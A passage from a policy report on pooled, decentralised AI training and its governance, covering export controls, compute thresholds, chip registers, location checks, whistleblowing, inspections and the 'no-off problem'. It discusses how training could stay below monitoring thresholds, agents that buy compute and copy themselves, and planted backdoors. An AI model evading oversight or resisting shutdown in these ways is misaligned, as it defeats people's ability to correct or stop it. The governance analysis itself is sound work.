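No existing pool would have exceeded the 12 million TPP limit, even if a restricted company had used the whole pool. INTELLECT-1's 112 H100s had about 1.8 million TPP. Covenant-72B averaged 24 participants with eight B200s each, or about 7 million TPP. A future pool with 42 such participants would exceed the limit.

The definition of linked data centres fits a consortium of medium-sized data centres much better than a pool of individuals' computers. The phrases that law firms quote from it concern how sites work together and don't require a common owner. A pool that trains one model shares resources, and its software may balance the work among members. But Covenant-72B's participants worked alone for 20 minutes at a time, which is a looser connection than "a unified whole" suggests. It is also doubtful whether one server in an office is a data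 centre in the ordinary sense, and a gaming computer in somebody's bedroom surely isn't.

A restricted company would also have to receive the computing power. If a Chinese start-up organised the pool, foreign members would be providing capacity for its benefit, and the rule could apply. A Chinese member of an American-organised pool supplies capacity and doesn't necessarily receive any. However, it gets a copy of the model if the pool works like Covenant-72B, and BIS's explanation mentions providing models to restricted companies. Read literally, that phrase might cover a developer that publishes its weights. BIS probably didn't intend this, since it would affect any developer of open models that rents chips abroad.

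Even if the rule did apply to a pool, it would be hard to enforce. A member with eight processors may not know how many others have joined, let alone who owns the organiser's parent company. A member who doesn't know about the prohibited use may not have broken any rule. An organiser with a list of the members' hardware could easily add up the pool's capacity, but it might not possess any of the chips, and the rule places duties mainly on those who supply or hold them.

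The older control might matter more for small owners, because the 50 per cent test has no minimum number of chips. A foreign company that devotes its only server to a Chinese organiser's run gives that organiser all of its computing power. BIS would still have to show that the server counts as a data centre and that the work was "for" the organiser.

A similar problem arises when a customer uses several unrelated cloud providers. Each provider must check its own customers, but law firms' accounts of the rule mention no duty to compare records with competitors. Chip suppliers are better placed to notice a pattern, because a supplier that serves several data centres collects customer information from all of them, and BIS can ask to see it. The rule may therefore bring together records that the cloud providers would never have exchanged, but these would reveal a pattern only if they contain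 enough detail to identify the same customer in different places.

### Does BIS have the authority?

According to Legal 500, BIS advised companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale describes the new rule as a significant exception to that widely cited guidance and doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

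BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' remote use of technologies such as AI chips. The bill had some support from both parties, but it had not become law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale published its analysis. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS's request for new powers makes it easier to argue that it lacked them. BIS can reply that the rule controls how companies use American chips after export, which export law has long covered. That reply is stronger when applied to a seller shipping new servers to a data centre than to a foreign operator that imported its chips lawfully and is only signing up a new customer. Pool members who already own their hardware would be in a similar position to that operator.

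### What the rule leaves untouched

The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. Chips there have never left the country, so there is no export to control, and National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't cover a Chinese company renting them. The January 2024 proposal targeted this kind of foreign customer.

The access threshold also does not apply to a pool that serves only unrestricted companies, however large. If European and Indian companies combined 100,000 H100s to train a model for themselves, the pool would far exceed 12 million TPP but would need no licence under the threshold. BIS controls would apply only if the chips or the computing power went to a restricted destination or user. For example, the same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The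 exception is when the recipient or its parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.

The rule also does not depend on how dangerous a model is. A restricted company needs the same licensed access to simulate the weather as to train a frontier model if both use the same amount of capacity. This makes the rule simpler to administer than a safety test, because a supplier can apply it without knowing anything about the model.

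Export controls do not cover finished models either. When BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, it also removed the rule's controls on the weights of advanced closed models. Covenant-72B's weights are public, so a company in a listed country can download them without renting American chips for training.

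## What would oversight of scattered hardware require?

Customer checks and export rules work through the companies that rent out or sell chips, so they reveal little about processors already in offices, universities and homes. To account for those, an authority would have to track the chips themselves or get reports from the people who run them. Most of the detailed proposals come from researchers who have a future treaty in mind, so the proposals go well beyond anything a government has adopted.

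### The strictest proposal

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would run the system day to day. The limits on training are far lower than those in current law:

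| Computing power used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and only listed training methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

Pluralis-8B, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B all fall into the second row. Their organisers would have had to give inspectors access to the code and the training data, and either country could have refused permission.

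To make these limits enforceable, the treaty adds a cluster threshold. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a group of that size is too slow to break the training limit in a reasonable time. They assume 8-bit calculations, which double an H100's speed, and half of peak performance:

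- **Combined speed:** 16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second
- **Time to reach 10²² FLOP:** about a week
- **Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP:** about two years

The treaty's definition of a cluster covers chips in one place, chips with fast links between them, and chips "networked to perform workloads together". The last category includes pools. INTELLECT-1's nodes averaged eight H100s each, which is below the limit, but the 112 H100s running at its peak would have counted as one cluster. The treaty would also restrict research into decentralised training methods that could allow superintelligence to emerge outside monitored facilities. This restriction might well cover successors to DiLoCo.

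Owners could keep their chips and keep using them for permitted work. Those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely, and governments could offer to buy the hardware or subsidise the electricity. Scher and colleagues expect little effect on hobbyists, which seems right for now. Universities would be affected more, because three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would be covered. Since the limit is fixed in terms of speed, it would reach smaller owners as chips improve. With newer chips, a single server can be enough. Eight B200s have a total processing performance of 288,000, compared with a limit of about 253,000, so every participant in Covenant-72B would have exceeded it alone.

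States would also have to find the clusters. The draft gives them 120 days to locate and register all of them, but its appendix on locating chips is less optimistic:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Expected registration | Most useful methods within a country |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
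| 100 | Day 100 | Owners' own reports, inspections, undercover operations |
| 16 | Second year | Owners' own reports, purchase schemes, undercover operations |
| 1 | Never | None |

For small clusters, then, the system depends heavily on owners coming forward.

Better algorithms would make the search harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. To keep pace, the cluster threshold would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and to less than one after three. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to restrict hardware and also research on more efficient training, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such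 a treaty.

### Six kinds of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes no position on what the rules should be and asks how states could check that others obey them. Inspectors would have two jobs. They would check that owners had described their use of known chips truthfully, and they would look for undeclared use, including on large, decentralised collections of chips. The paper describes six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle do both jobs:

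| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip keeps a signed record of what it computed | Skilled attackers can probably defeat current versions |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that passes between chips | Both sides must trust the devices, which still need development |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked, and trusted computers repeat some of the work | Unsolved technical problems |
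| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

An oversight system is only as effective as its weakest step, because a state that wants to cheat will exploit that step. With scattered hardware, the weakest step is probably finding the chips. Inspectors can install taps and sensors only once they know where the chips are, and doing so in hundreds of offices and spare rooms would be a huge job.

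Security features inside chips would suit scattered hardware better because they go wherever the chip goes, but their record is poor. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features made by Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair these flaws in finished chips. Replacing just the roughly four million data-centre processors Nvidia shipped in 2023 could cost $120 billion, if each replacement cost as much as an H100. States could begin with whistleblowing and interviews, which need no new technology.

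The paper covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects. No pool described so far was that large. The paper also proposes safeguards against abuse. For example, a secured computer could examine a company's code and weights but report only whether they comply. If inspectors could disable chips remotely, several parties would have to agree before anyone did so.

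### Registers and location checks

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates from a simulation that distributed training could exceed existing thresholds on hardware too small to be registered, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, then rates possible countermeasures:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Status in early December 2026 |
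|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | US bill on location checks close to passing |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Only in the draft treaty |
| Whistleblower scheme | High | Low | Very low | US bill on chip exports passed by the Senate |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Only proposed for AI |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | Rahman advises against them |
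| Traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium | Rahman advises against it |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement rather than the result of trials. They also concern a single wealthy developer that secretly runs many small sites. Some of the measures would be stronger against a pool of independent owners, and others would be weaker.

A **chip register** is a list of who holds which chips. Owners report when they buy, sell or scrap a chip, much as they would with a car. Rahman considers registers especially effective against scattered training because such training wastes computing power and so needs more chips than the same run in one building. The more chips a developer needs, the harder it is to find enough unregistered ones.

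**Location checks** can show whether the register is accurate. A server at a known place sends the chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. It would also be a warning sign if many chips suddenly stopped answering.

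This is good enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in northern China. It is much less useful for finding a pool, because every millisecond of ordinary network delay adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. Even an exact address wouldn't show what the chip was doing. A register might reveal that one company had spread thousands of chips across many small sites, but the members of a pool would appear as unrelated owners with a few chips each.

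Rahman also discusses chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licence, and chips that exchange data at high speed only with an approved group. Low-communication training was designed for slow connections, so the second idea would affect pools only if it covered those too. Existing chips have neither feature, and manufacturers can't add either one without suitable firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip). Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust versions would take two to five years to develop, although weaker ones might be ready in months.

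The United States may soon require location checks for advanced AI chips by law. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require these checks and oblige chipmakers to report credible signs that chips have gone to forbidden users, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The department would also study further safeguards. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted in November that the Trump administration had not endorsed the act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed an annual defence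 bill every year for half a century.

The act targets smuggling. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, says it aims to tag any chip that leaves the United States so that officials can tell which country it goes to. Tagging exports would not produce a register of American owners or reveal anything about a pool whose members all hold their chips legally.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has doubts about even this narrower task, calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The column, by a former congressman, compares the act with a 1998 law that put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. If buyers reacted to tracked chips the same way, American location checks would cover a shrinking share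 of the world's hardware.

Rahman rates the burden of a register as low. For a university or small firm, it would mostly mean paperwork if the register covered only specialised chips. Privacy is a greater concern when the owner is a private person, because the entry might list their home address and the valuable equipment kept there. Scher and colleagues' draft avoids most of this by exempting groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents from registration, but that exemption would also cover many members of pools.

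### Counting memory as well as speed

Cluster thresholds have traditionally been based only on chip speed. But memory determines how large a model a group of chips can hold, and some chips have much more memory than others of the same speed. Two clusters can therefore be equally fast but differ greatly in the models they can train.

Rahman proposes requiring registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in computing power or memory (1,280 gigabytes). A developer who stayed below both limits would have to train a smaller model or divide it among more sites, and both waste computing power. By Rahman's estimate, achieving the same model quality would take about five times as many sites, and reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 50 per cent more. The proposal would therefore make secret training harder without preventing it. Its main benefit may be indirect, since more sites mean more purchases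 and more people who could reveal the training.

Scher and colleagues' treaty now includes the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit in its main definition, although its appendix on locating chips still mentions only speed. No government has adopted such a limit.

Gaming computers, workstations and most single servers would stay below the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Rahman expects the limit to affect mainly groups of 17 or more specialised chips, but some newer chips have 144 gigabytes each, and nine of those would exceed it. The limit could also affect people who only run models. The weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte, so a university running one for its researchers would already need most of the permitted memory.

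### Rewarding people who report violations

A developer training a model across hundreds of secret sites needs people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of those people might tell the authorities. The same training run in one secure building would need a smaller team. Rahman therefore thinks whistleblower schemes work particularly well against scattered training. These schemes also need no new technology and apply to chips already in use.

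The usual model is the programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would do the same for illegal chip exports. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an article on the Indian news site Mangalorean.com, gives the main provisions:

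- BIS must open a secure reporting platform within 120 days of the act becoming law.
- A credible report must lead to a formal investigation within 60 days, and the informant receives an update every 30 days.
- Informants receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected if their information is original and leads to successful enforcement.
- Employers may not dismiss or harass staff who lawfully report a violation.

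The act covers only exports. Rahman wants a similar scheme for unauthorised training, but rewards based on fines would work only where the fines are large. California can impose at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53, which would give an informant $100,000 to $300,000. A small start-up faces no civil penalty under that law, so someone who reported such a company would get nothing.

In a pool of independent owners, each member installs a machine at home or in the office and may know nothing about the others. Members of an open pool may see nothing to report, especially if the organiser has announced the run publicly, as Covenant AI and Pluralis did. But openness also helps an authority. Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B, so an official could have joined and learned the size of the model, the training recipe and the number of active participants.

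Rahman rates whistleblower schemes as weak against states because one country can't easily protect people in another. Scher and colleagues propose that governments offer asylum to informants and their families. They add that paying for information might look like bribing citizens to betray their own country.

Of the measures, this one burdens universities and small firms the least, since people who follow the rules don't have to do anything. Officials could still investigate an innocent researcher after a false or malicious tip, which is a reason to require credible evidence before they act.

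### Inspections at short notice

Inspectors can confirm leads from a register or an informant. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could watch the site and check departing vehicles in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. Rahman cites as a precedent the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia allowed each other at nuclear sites.

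Nuclear sites are few and large, whereas Pluralis-8B had 330 nodes from contributors. Twenty inspections would have covered 6 per cent of those nodes, even if they had all been in the same country. Inspectors wouldn't need to visit every node, because records at one site may lead them to the rest. Rahman recommends visiting suspected sites at the same time, since training with modern methods can continue after losing a few nodes.

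A more basic weakness of the draft is that a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by also letting both countries rely on their own intelligence services.

Inspections are the most intrusive measure. A company can show officials around a server room fairly easily, but many countries would require a court order to inspect a node in somebody's bedroom. A university might also have to protect medical records or unpublished research stored on the same machines. The draft requires inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the treaty.

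Ordinary financial investigation would avoid some of these problems. Rahman notes that a private developer who secretly bought enough chips to train a frontier model would leave a conspicuous trail of payments. Tracing payments would work less well against a pool whose members had bought their machines years earlier for other purposes.

### Why Rahman rejects bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring

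A government could try to control pools through their internet connections with a **bandwidth cap**, which limits how much data a site can send and receive. Rahman rates caps as highly effective against private groups if a government could enforce them, because slower connections make scattered training more expensive. But low-communication methods work at such modest speeds that, to hinder a handful of training runs, a government would have to slow millions of homes, schools and small firms to far below what ordinary households use today. In April 2026, the average American connection could download at 310 Mbps and upload at 57 Mbps.

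**Traffic monitoring** would look for suspicious patterns without interfering with connections. Almost all internet traffic is encrypted, so an internet provider could see only how much data a customer sends, when, and to which addresses. Training can look like normal use in all these respects. Rahman therefore expects monitoring to miss most of it, though further research might change that. Kryś and colleagues were slightly more hopeful about training divided among cloud providers. They suggested that data volumes and addresses might reveal it, but only if the providers shared information.

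Monitoring would also intrude considerably on privacy, since providers would have to analyse every customer's connections to find the few who belong to a pool. Hospitals that back up scans and studios that exchange video files would presumably trigger false alarms.

### The case for watching chips anyway

Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls will stay relevant because a scattered run still needs chips. Large companies can also adopt any improvement discovered through pooled training, so whoever has the most chips should stay ahead. Chips are unlikely to become cheap, since fast memory alone accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced ones. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on that memory and on the networking equipment inside each node.

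The policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made a similar case in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They argued that only around a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity, across all their sites, for a frontier model, and that a government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up. Heim and Pilz added that linking many small sites would require large amounts of fibre-optic cable, and that the construction would be easy to spot.

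The point about cables is weaker now, because Covenant-72B's participants trained the model over ordinary internet connections. The point about chips still holds for the largest models. If a register had covered 95 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about one million would have been unregistered. A secret project to repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days with 10,000 nodes would need an estimated 870,000 H100s, or about 87 per cent of that unregistered supply.

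The same register would be far less effective for smaller training runs. A 100-day run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s in a single data centre. Even six times as many would be less than 2 per cent of the unregistered million.

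## Can a model trained by a pool be tested, corrected or shut down?

An authority that finds a pool may still be unable to stop it, and an organiser who discovers that the model is dangerous faces the same problem. "Shutting down" can mean halting a training run, stopping a model that people already use, or recalling weights that the developer has published. The answer also depends on whether the pool's organisers publish the weights, as Covenant AI did, or keep them secret, as Pluralis plans to:

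| | Company's closed model | Company's open-weight model | Pooled model, public weights | Pooled model, secret weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt training | The company stops it | The company stops it | The organiser stops it, but participants keep their copies | The organiser stops it; without one, enough nodes must leave |
| Stop a model in use | The company turns off its service | Every host must stop | Every host must stop | Enough nodes must leave |
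| Recall weights | Unnecessary unless someone has stolen them | Practically impossible | Practically impossible | Unnecessary while the secrecy holds |

Halting a pooled run can delay training considerably, even though participants keep their copies of the model. Covenant-72B's participants waited for the validator's list in each round, so Covenant AI could have ended the joint run by switching the validator off. Each participant would have kept a complete copy of the partly trained model. If the run had stopped at its midpoint, a single participant would have needed about two years to finish the training, compared with about six weeks for the pool. But several participants could have finished much sooner than one alone by regrouping under a new organiser. Jacob Steeves started a new project on Covenant AI's old subnet four days after the company left Bittensor.

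Published weights are hard to withdraw because other people can keep copies. Covenant-72B is a file of about 145 gigabytes, and its Apache licence gives everyone a permanent right to copy and change it. The Chinese hosting site GitCode has a mirror of it, and another user has uploaded a copy of Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B-Chat* to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Both copies would remain if Covenant AI deleted its own files. The same is true of any open-weight model released by a company.

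### The no-off problem

Pooling could make the biggest difference to models in use. Kryś and colleagues point out that publishing weights doesn't give everyone the means to run a large model at scale, because that takes specialised chips that most people can't afford and that are mostly in data centres. An authority can intervene at those data centres. In a true peer-to-peer network, where the nodes organise all the work among themselves, people might train and run a model with no obvious point where anyone could intervene. Kryś and colleagues add that the problem is worse if the model acts as an agent. No pool has yet worked without an organiser, so their argument is about the future.

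The name "no-off problem" comes from Alexander Long, a supporter of pooled training. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a system in which paid contributors train a model together, own shares in it and jointly run it for customers. The model exists only in pieces on their machines. Long is the founder and chief executive of Pluralis, according to Habibian's podcast *Alexander Long on Pluralis Research and protocol learning for frontier models*, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He nevertheless calls the no-off problem the most significant long-term risk of this approach.

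A pool's model keeps working when nodes leave, as long as the remaining ones hold all of its pieces between them. Contributors earn money from the model, so the more useful it is, the less they want to leave, and newcomers have a reason to replace those who do. Long also considers a model that can influence people well enough to recruit more computing power, which wouldn't require self-awareness. Outsiders could try to ruin a dangerous training run by paying to join and contributing bad work, but this becomes harder as pools get better at checking contributions. If a pool's defences against sabotage are excellent, Long thinks the only option left might be to physically disrupt the communication networks.

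Long writes that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time. In fact, it would be enough to remove every node that holds one particular piece, provided nobody has saved a copy of it. Suppose a model has five pieces with 12 nodes each, about as many contributors as each middle stage of Pluralis-8B had, and an authority shuts down 90 per cent of the nodes at random:

- **Chance that a given piece survives:** 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72 per cent
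- **Chance that all five survive:** 0.72⁵ ≈ 19 per cent

With 100 nodes per piece, the chance that all five pieces survive is above 99.9 per cent. An authority could probably break up a small pool this way, but not a large one.

Running a model over the internet is also slow and expensive. Petals, a volunteer network that Long mentions, has run a 70-billion-parameter model at up to 6 tokens per second. That is fast enough for a conversation, but an agent writing 100,000 tokens would need more than four and a half hours. Long acknowledges that a data centre can run a finished model more cheaply, which is why the business plan depends on keeping the weights secret. Anyone who can download a model like Covenant-72B has little reason to run it over a peer-to-peer network.

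*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes two ways control can fail. In an "accountability gap", an authority can't identify anyone responsible. In an "incapacitation gap", it knows who is responsible, but that person can't change the running system. The paper's example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. The program kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison.

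The comparison with AI is imperfect because Ethereum's computers can run a small program like Tornado Cash alongside everything else they do, whereas a large language model needs powerful processors that someone has to keep paying for. Hu and Rong answer that an AI agent might pay for its own computing. They describe Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own tokens, buy computing time and create modified copies of themselves when their market value passes a certain level. These agents change things like their prompts and how often they post, which requires no new training. An agent without an off switch could therefore just as well use a model trained by a company instead of a pool.

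Since orders may come too late for such systems, Hu and Rong want designers to build limits into the software from the start. Pluralis's expiring passes are a simple example, because a run stops if nobody renews them. But somebody has to control the renewals, and Hu and Rong insist that people must be able to see how such power works and contest it.

### Does decentralisation lower the risk?

Long concludes that pooled training would make advanced AI safer overall, despite the no-off problem. Most of the premises behind this argument look weaker now than they did in 2024.

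Long expects companies to stop giving models away, because nobody can spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on a model and never earn the money back. The choice would then be between a few closed companies and pools. Two years later, companies still publish strong models. One reason, according to Hu and Rong, is that companies that can't match the leaders' computing budgets compete by releasing weights, which attracts developers. Long could still be right, since companies can change their policy at any time.

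Long also expects paid pools to become far larger than any company's data centres, and compares the roughly 17 gigawatts that Bitcoin's miners used in 2022 with the 0.24 gigawatts that 350,000 H100s would draw, the number Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Electricity is a misleading measure because AI chips cost much more per watt than mining machines. Epoch AI calculates that the miners' equipment is worth about as much as a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which would make the miners' advantage over Meta's chips about fourfold rather than 70-fold. The largest single site now has three times as many H100-equivalents as Meta planned to own.

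The claim about openness is better supported. Long argues that everyone in a pool knows the training text and the algorithms, so users needn't worry that a company has secretly built in harmful behaviour. Covenant AI and Pluralis both named their training text and described their methods. But a published list of texts wouldn't reveal a backdoor that a dishonest contributor had planted during training. A single organisation can also be just as open, as LLM360 was with K2.

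Much of the argument depends on how contributors would govern the model. Long expects them to agree on safety standards and reject dangerous changes, since no single member could make such changes alone. But in describing the no-off problem, Long assumes that the same people would hesitate to switch off a profitable model. They might be just as reluctant to accept safety rules that drove customers away. Large owners could also dominate decisions, because Long proposes to allocate ownership by the computing power each member contributes and notes that big data centres could join.

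Long's aims don't suggest strict rules either. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), an essay from a few months earlier, Long describes the goal as an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the large companies. The early uses it lists include changing the safety settings that a model's original developers chose. The essay leaves the effects on AI safety to later posts.

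Long's last argument is that cooperation would end the race between companies, in which fear of falling behind leads to careless decisions. Ending the race would require most developers to join the same pool. Several separate pools already exist, and a successful one would give the large companies another competitor to worry about.

### Would secret weights make a model easier to control?

If a pool could keep its weights secret, its model would have some of the advantages of a closed model. Nobody could download the model and train away its safeguards. There would be only one version, so a correction would reach every user at once, and the pool could refuse service to anyone who misused the model.

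But these powers belong to the pool, which might not use them. Outside researchers couldn't examine the weights, and an authority couldn't obtain a copy for testing unless the pool cooperated. To stop the model, an authority would also have to persuade or force enough contributors to leave. If the weights are published, an authority can't stop the model everywhere but can at least study it and warn people about it.

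Secret weights therefore help if someone trustworthy can change the model or switch it off, and make matters worse if nobody can. Pluralis-8B was close to having someone in that position, because Pluralis controlled who could join and had nodes in every stage. The company says it wants a system that works without a central organiser, which would bring it closer to a situation where nobody can change the model or switch it off.

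### Who tests the model and repairs it?

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B-Chat on 13 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. None measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests or how much it could help someone build a weapon. Their report also includes sample answers on topics from logic puzzles to planning a house move, but describes no safety testing. Their model card, the page that accompanies the download, doesn't mention safety or known limitations.

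Avraham and colleagues' model card for Pluralis-8B covers the model's architecture, training settings and training text, but has no entry for safety tests either. This is easier to excuse, since they were trying to show that the system could match conventional training, not to produce a leading model. The law didn't require such tests from either project, because both models are far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But a pool that organised a much larger run in the same way would release a powerful model that nobody had tested for dangers.

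Repairing a fault would take little computing power. Covenant AI made the chatbot version of its model with about 14.8 billion tokens of further training, little more than 1 per cent of the text used in pre-training. A university with a suitable server could try to correct a dangerous behaviour in the same way. Getting people to use the corrected version is harder. A company with a closed model can replace the version it runs, but people who have downloaded Covenant-72B would have to hear about the problem and choose to switch.

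It is also unclear who would take on the work. The Block reported in April that Covenant AI, the company that knows the model best, was leaving Bittensor, the network that rewarded the model's contributors. The licence does not require either of them to maintain the model.

If someone had planted the fault, investigators would want to know who did it and when. Covenant AI published saved versions of the model from different points in the run, which could help show when the behaviour first appeared. Identifying the culprit would be harder, because Bittensor gives participants numbers that can change owners. For the same reason, Lidin and colleagues can say only that at least 70 participants took part. Pluralis was better prepared because it linked each node to an account, recorded when each node was present, and saved the model every 500 steps. It could have gone back to a version from before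 the fault and trained again from there.

Nobody is clearly required to report an incident with either model, because both are too small for the legal reporting rules to apply. An incident could also go unnoticed, because Covenant AI can't see what people do with a downloaded copy, whereas a company that runs a closed model can check its own records for misuse. The model card doesn't tell users how to report a dangerous fault. An organiser could fix this cheaply by naming a contact before the run begins and setting aside some money for repairs.

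The organiser of a pool above the legal thresholds would normally have to report incidents. Without an organiser, each contributor could reasonably assume that reporting was someone else's job, which would create the accountability gap Hu and Rong describe.

### What pooling is good for

Pools also have benefits that could justify some loss of control. They let people outside the large companies take part in training big models and study the process. Researchers can use the saved versions of Covenant-72B, for example, to examine how abilities develop during training, which they can't do with a closed model.

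Supporters also hope pools will spread power more widely. Long gives the example of AI tutors. If pupils everywhere learn from a few companies' models, those companies influence how a generation thinks about questions such as whether oligopolies are bad. Smaller countries, which can't afford to train a leading model alone, could contribute to a joint one and have a say in its design. Kryś and colleagues likewise think cheap, collectively owned models could help keep people and nations from losing economic and political power.

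Existing pools have achieved only part of this. Covenant AI and Pluralis chose the training text and the design themselves, so their contributors shared the work but made few of the decisions. Companies' open-weight models already give people access to capable AI, but a pool could free people from relying on those companies to keep publishing.

Pools may have their clearest advantage in training on private data. Kryś and colleagues mention conversations, measurements from cars and security-camera recordings, which owners hesitate to hand over to an AI company. In a pool, the owners could train on such data without sending it anywhere. Countries could also cooperate on a model without moving their citizens' data across borders. The updates can still leak information about the data, so the owners would need further protection. A pool can offer this benefit without admitting strangers or giving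 up a central organiser. For example, a group of hospitals could form a permissioned pool, make one member responsible for the model, and keep the ability to stop it.

### How much risk do pools add today?

Kryś and colleagues recommend judging pools by their "marginal risk", the risk they add beyond what people can already do without them. The researchers think governments may not need to intervene if models trained by pools stay far behind the leading ones and society has time to develop defences.

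By that standard, today's pools add very little. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Covenant-72B, the largest pooled model, performs roughly like models from 2023. Someone planning a cyberattack would get much more help from the best open-weight model, which also can't be recalled. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't require a pool either, because it takes only a little extra training.

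Small specialised models, such as those for biology, can be dangerous. A pool makes little difference to this risk, because a single laboratory can train a model that needs little computing power.

This judgement would change if companies stopped publishing their best models. Once pools overtook the last open release, they would be the main source of stronger models that nobody could recall. If that release had taken as much computing power to train as Grok 4, a pool would need a run about a thousand times the size of Covenant-72B's to match it. Pools would reach that size in a little over two years at the 20-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured up to 2025, or in more than four years at fivefold growth. Better training methods would shorten that time, and the penalty for using many nodes would lengthen it.

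Pools could also become dangerous sooner by improving companies' open models instead of training their own from scratch. Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers well, and the pool would start only a few months behind the frontier. INTELLECT-2 was an early attempt at this and brought only small gains. Templar Research's *checkpoint one* describes Covenant AI's plan for a platform that pays participants to generate the attempts from which a model learns. If such a platform made a strong open model considerably better at hacking, for instance, the improved model could be more dangerous than any already available for download, and the original developer's safety tests would no longer apply to it.

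The no-off problem would arise only if a capable model had secret weights, many paying customers, no organiser and enough nodes to keep running after losing most of them. No existing pool is close to meeting these conditions. Researchers have tested the method for keeping weights secret only in simulations with small models, and Pluralis-8B couldn't have run for a day without Pluralis.
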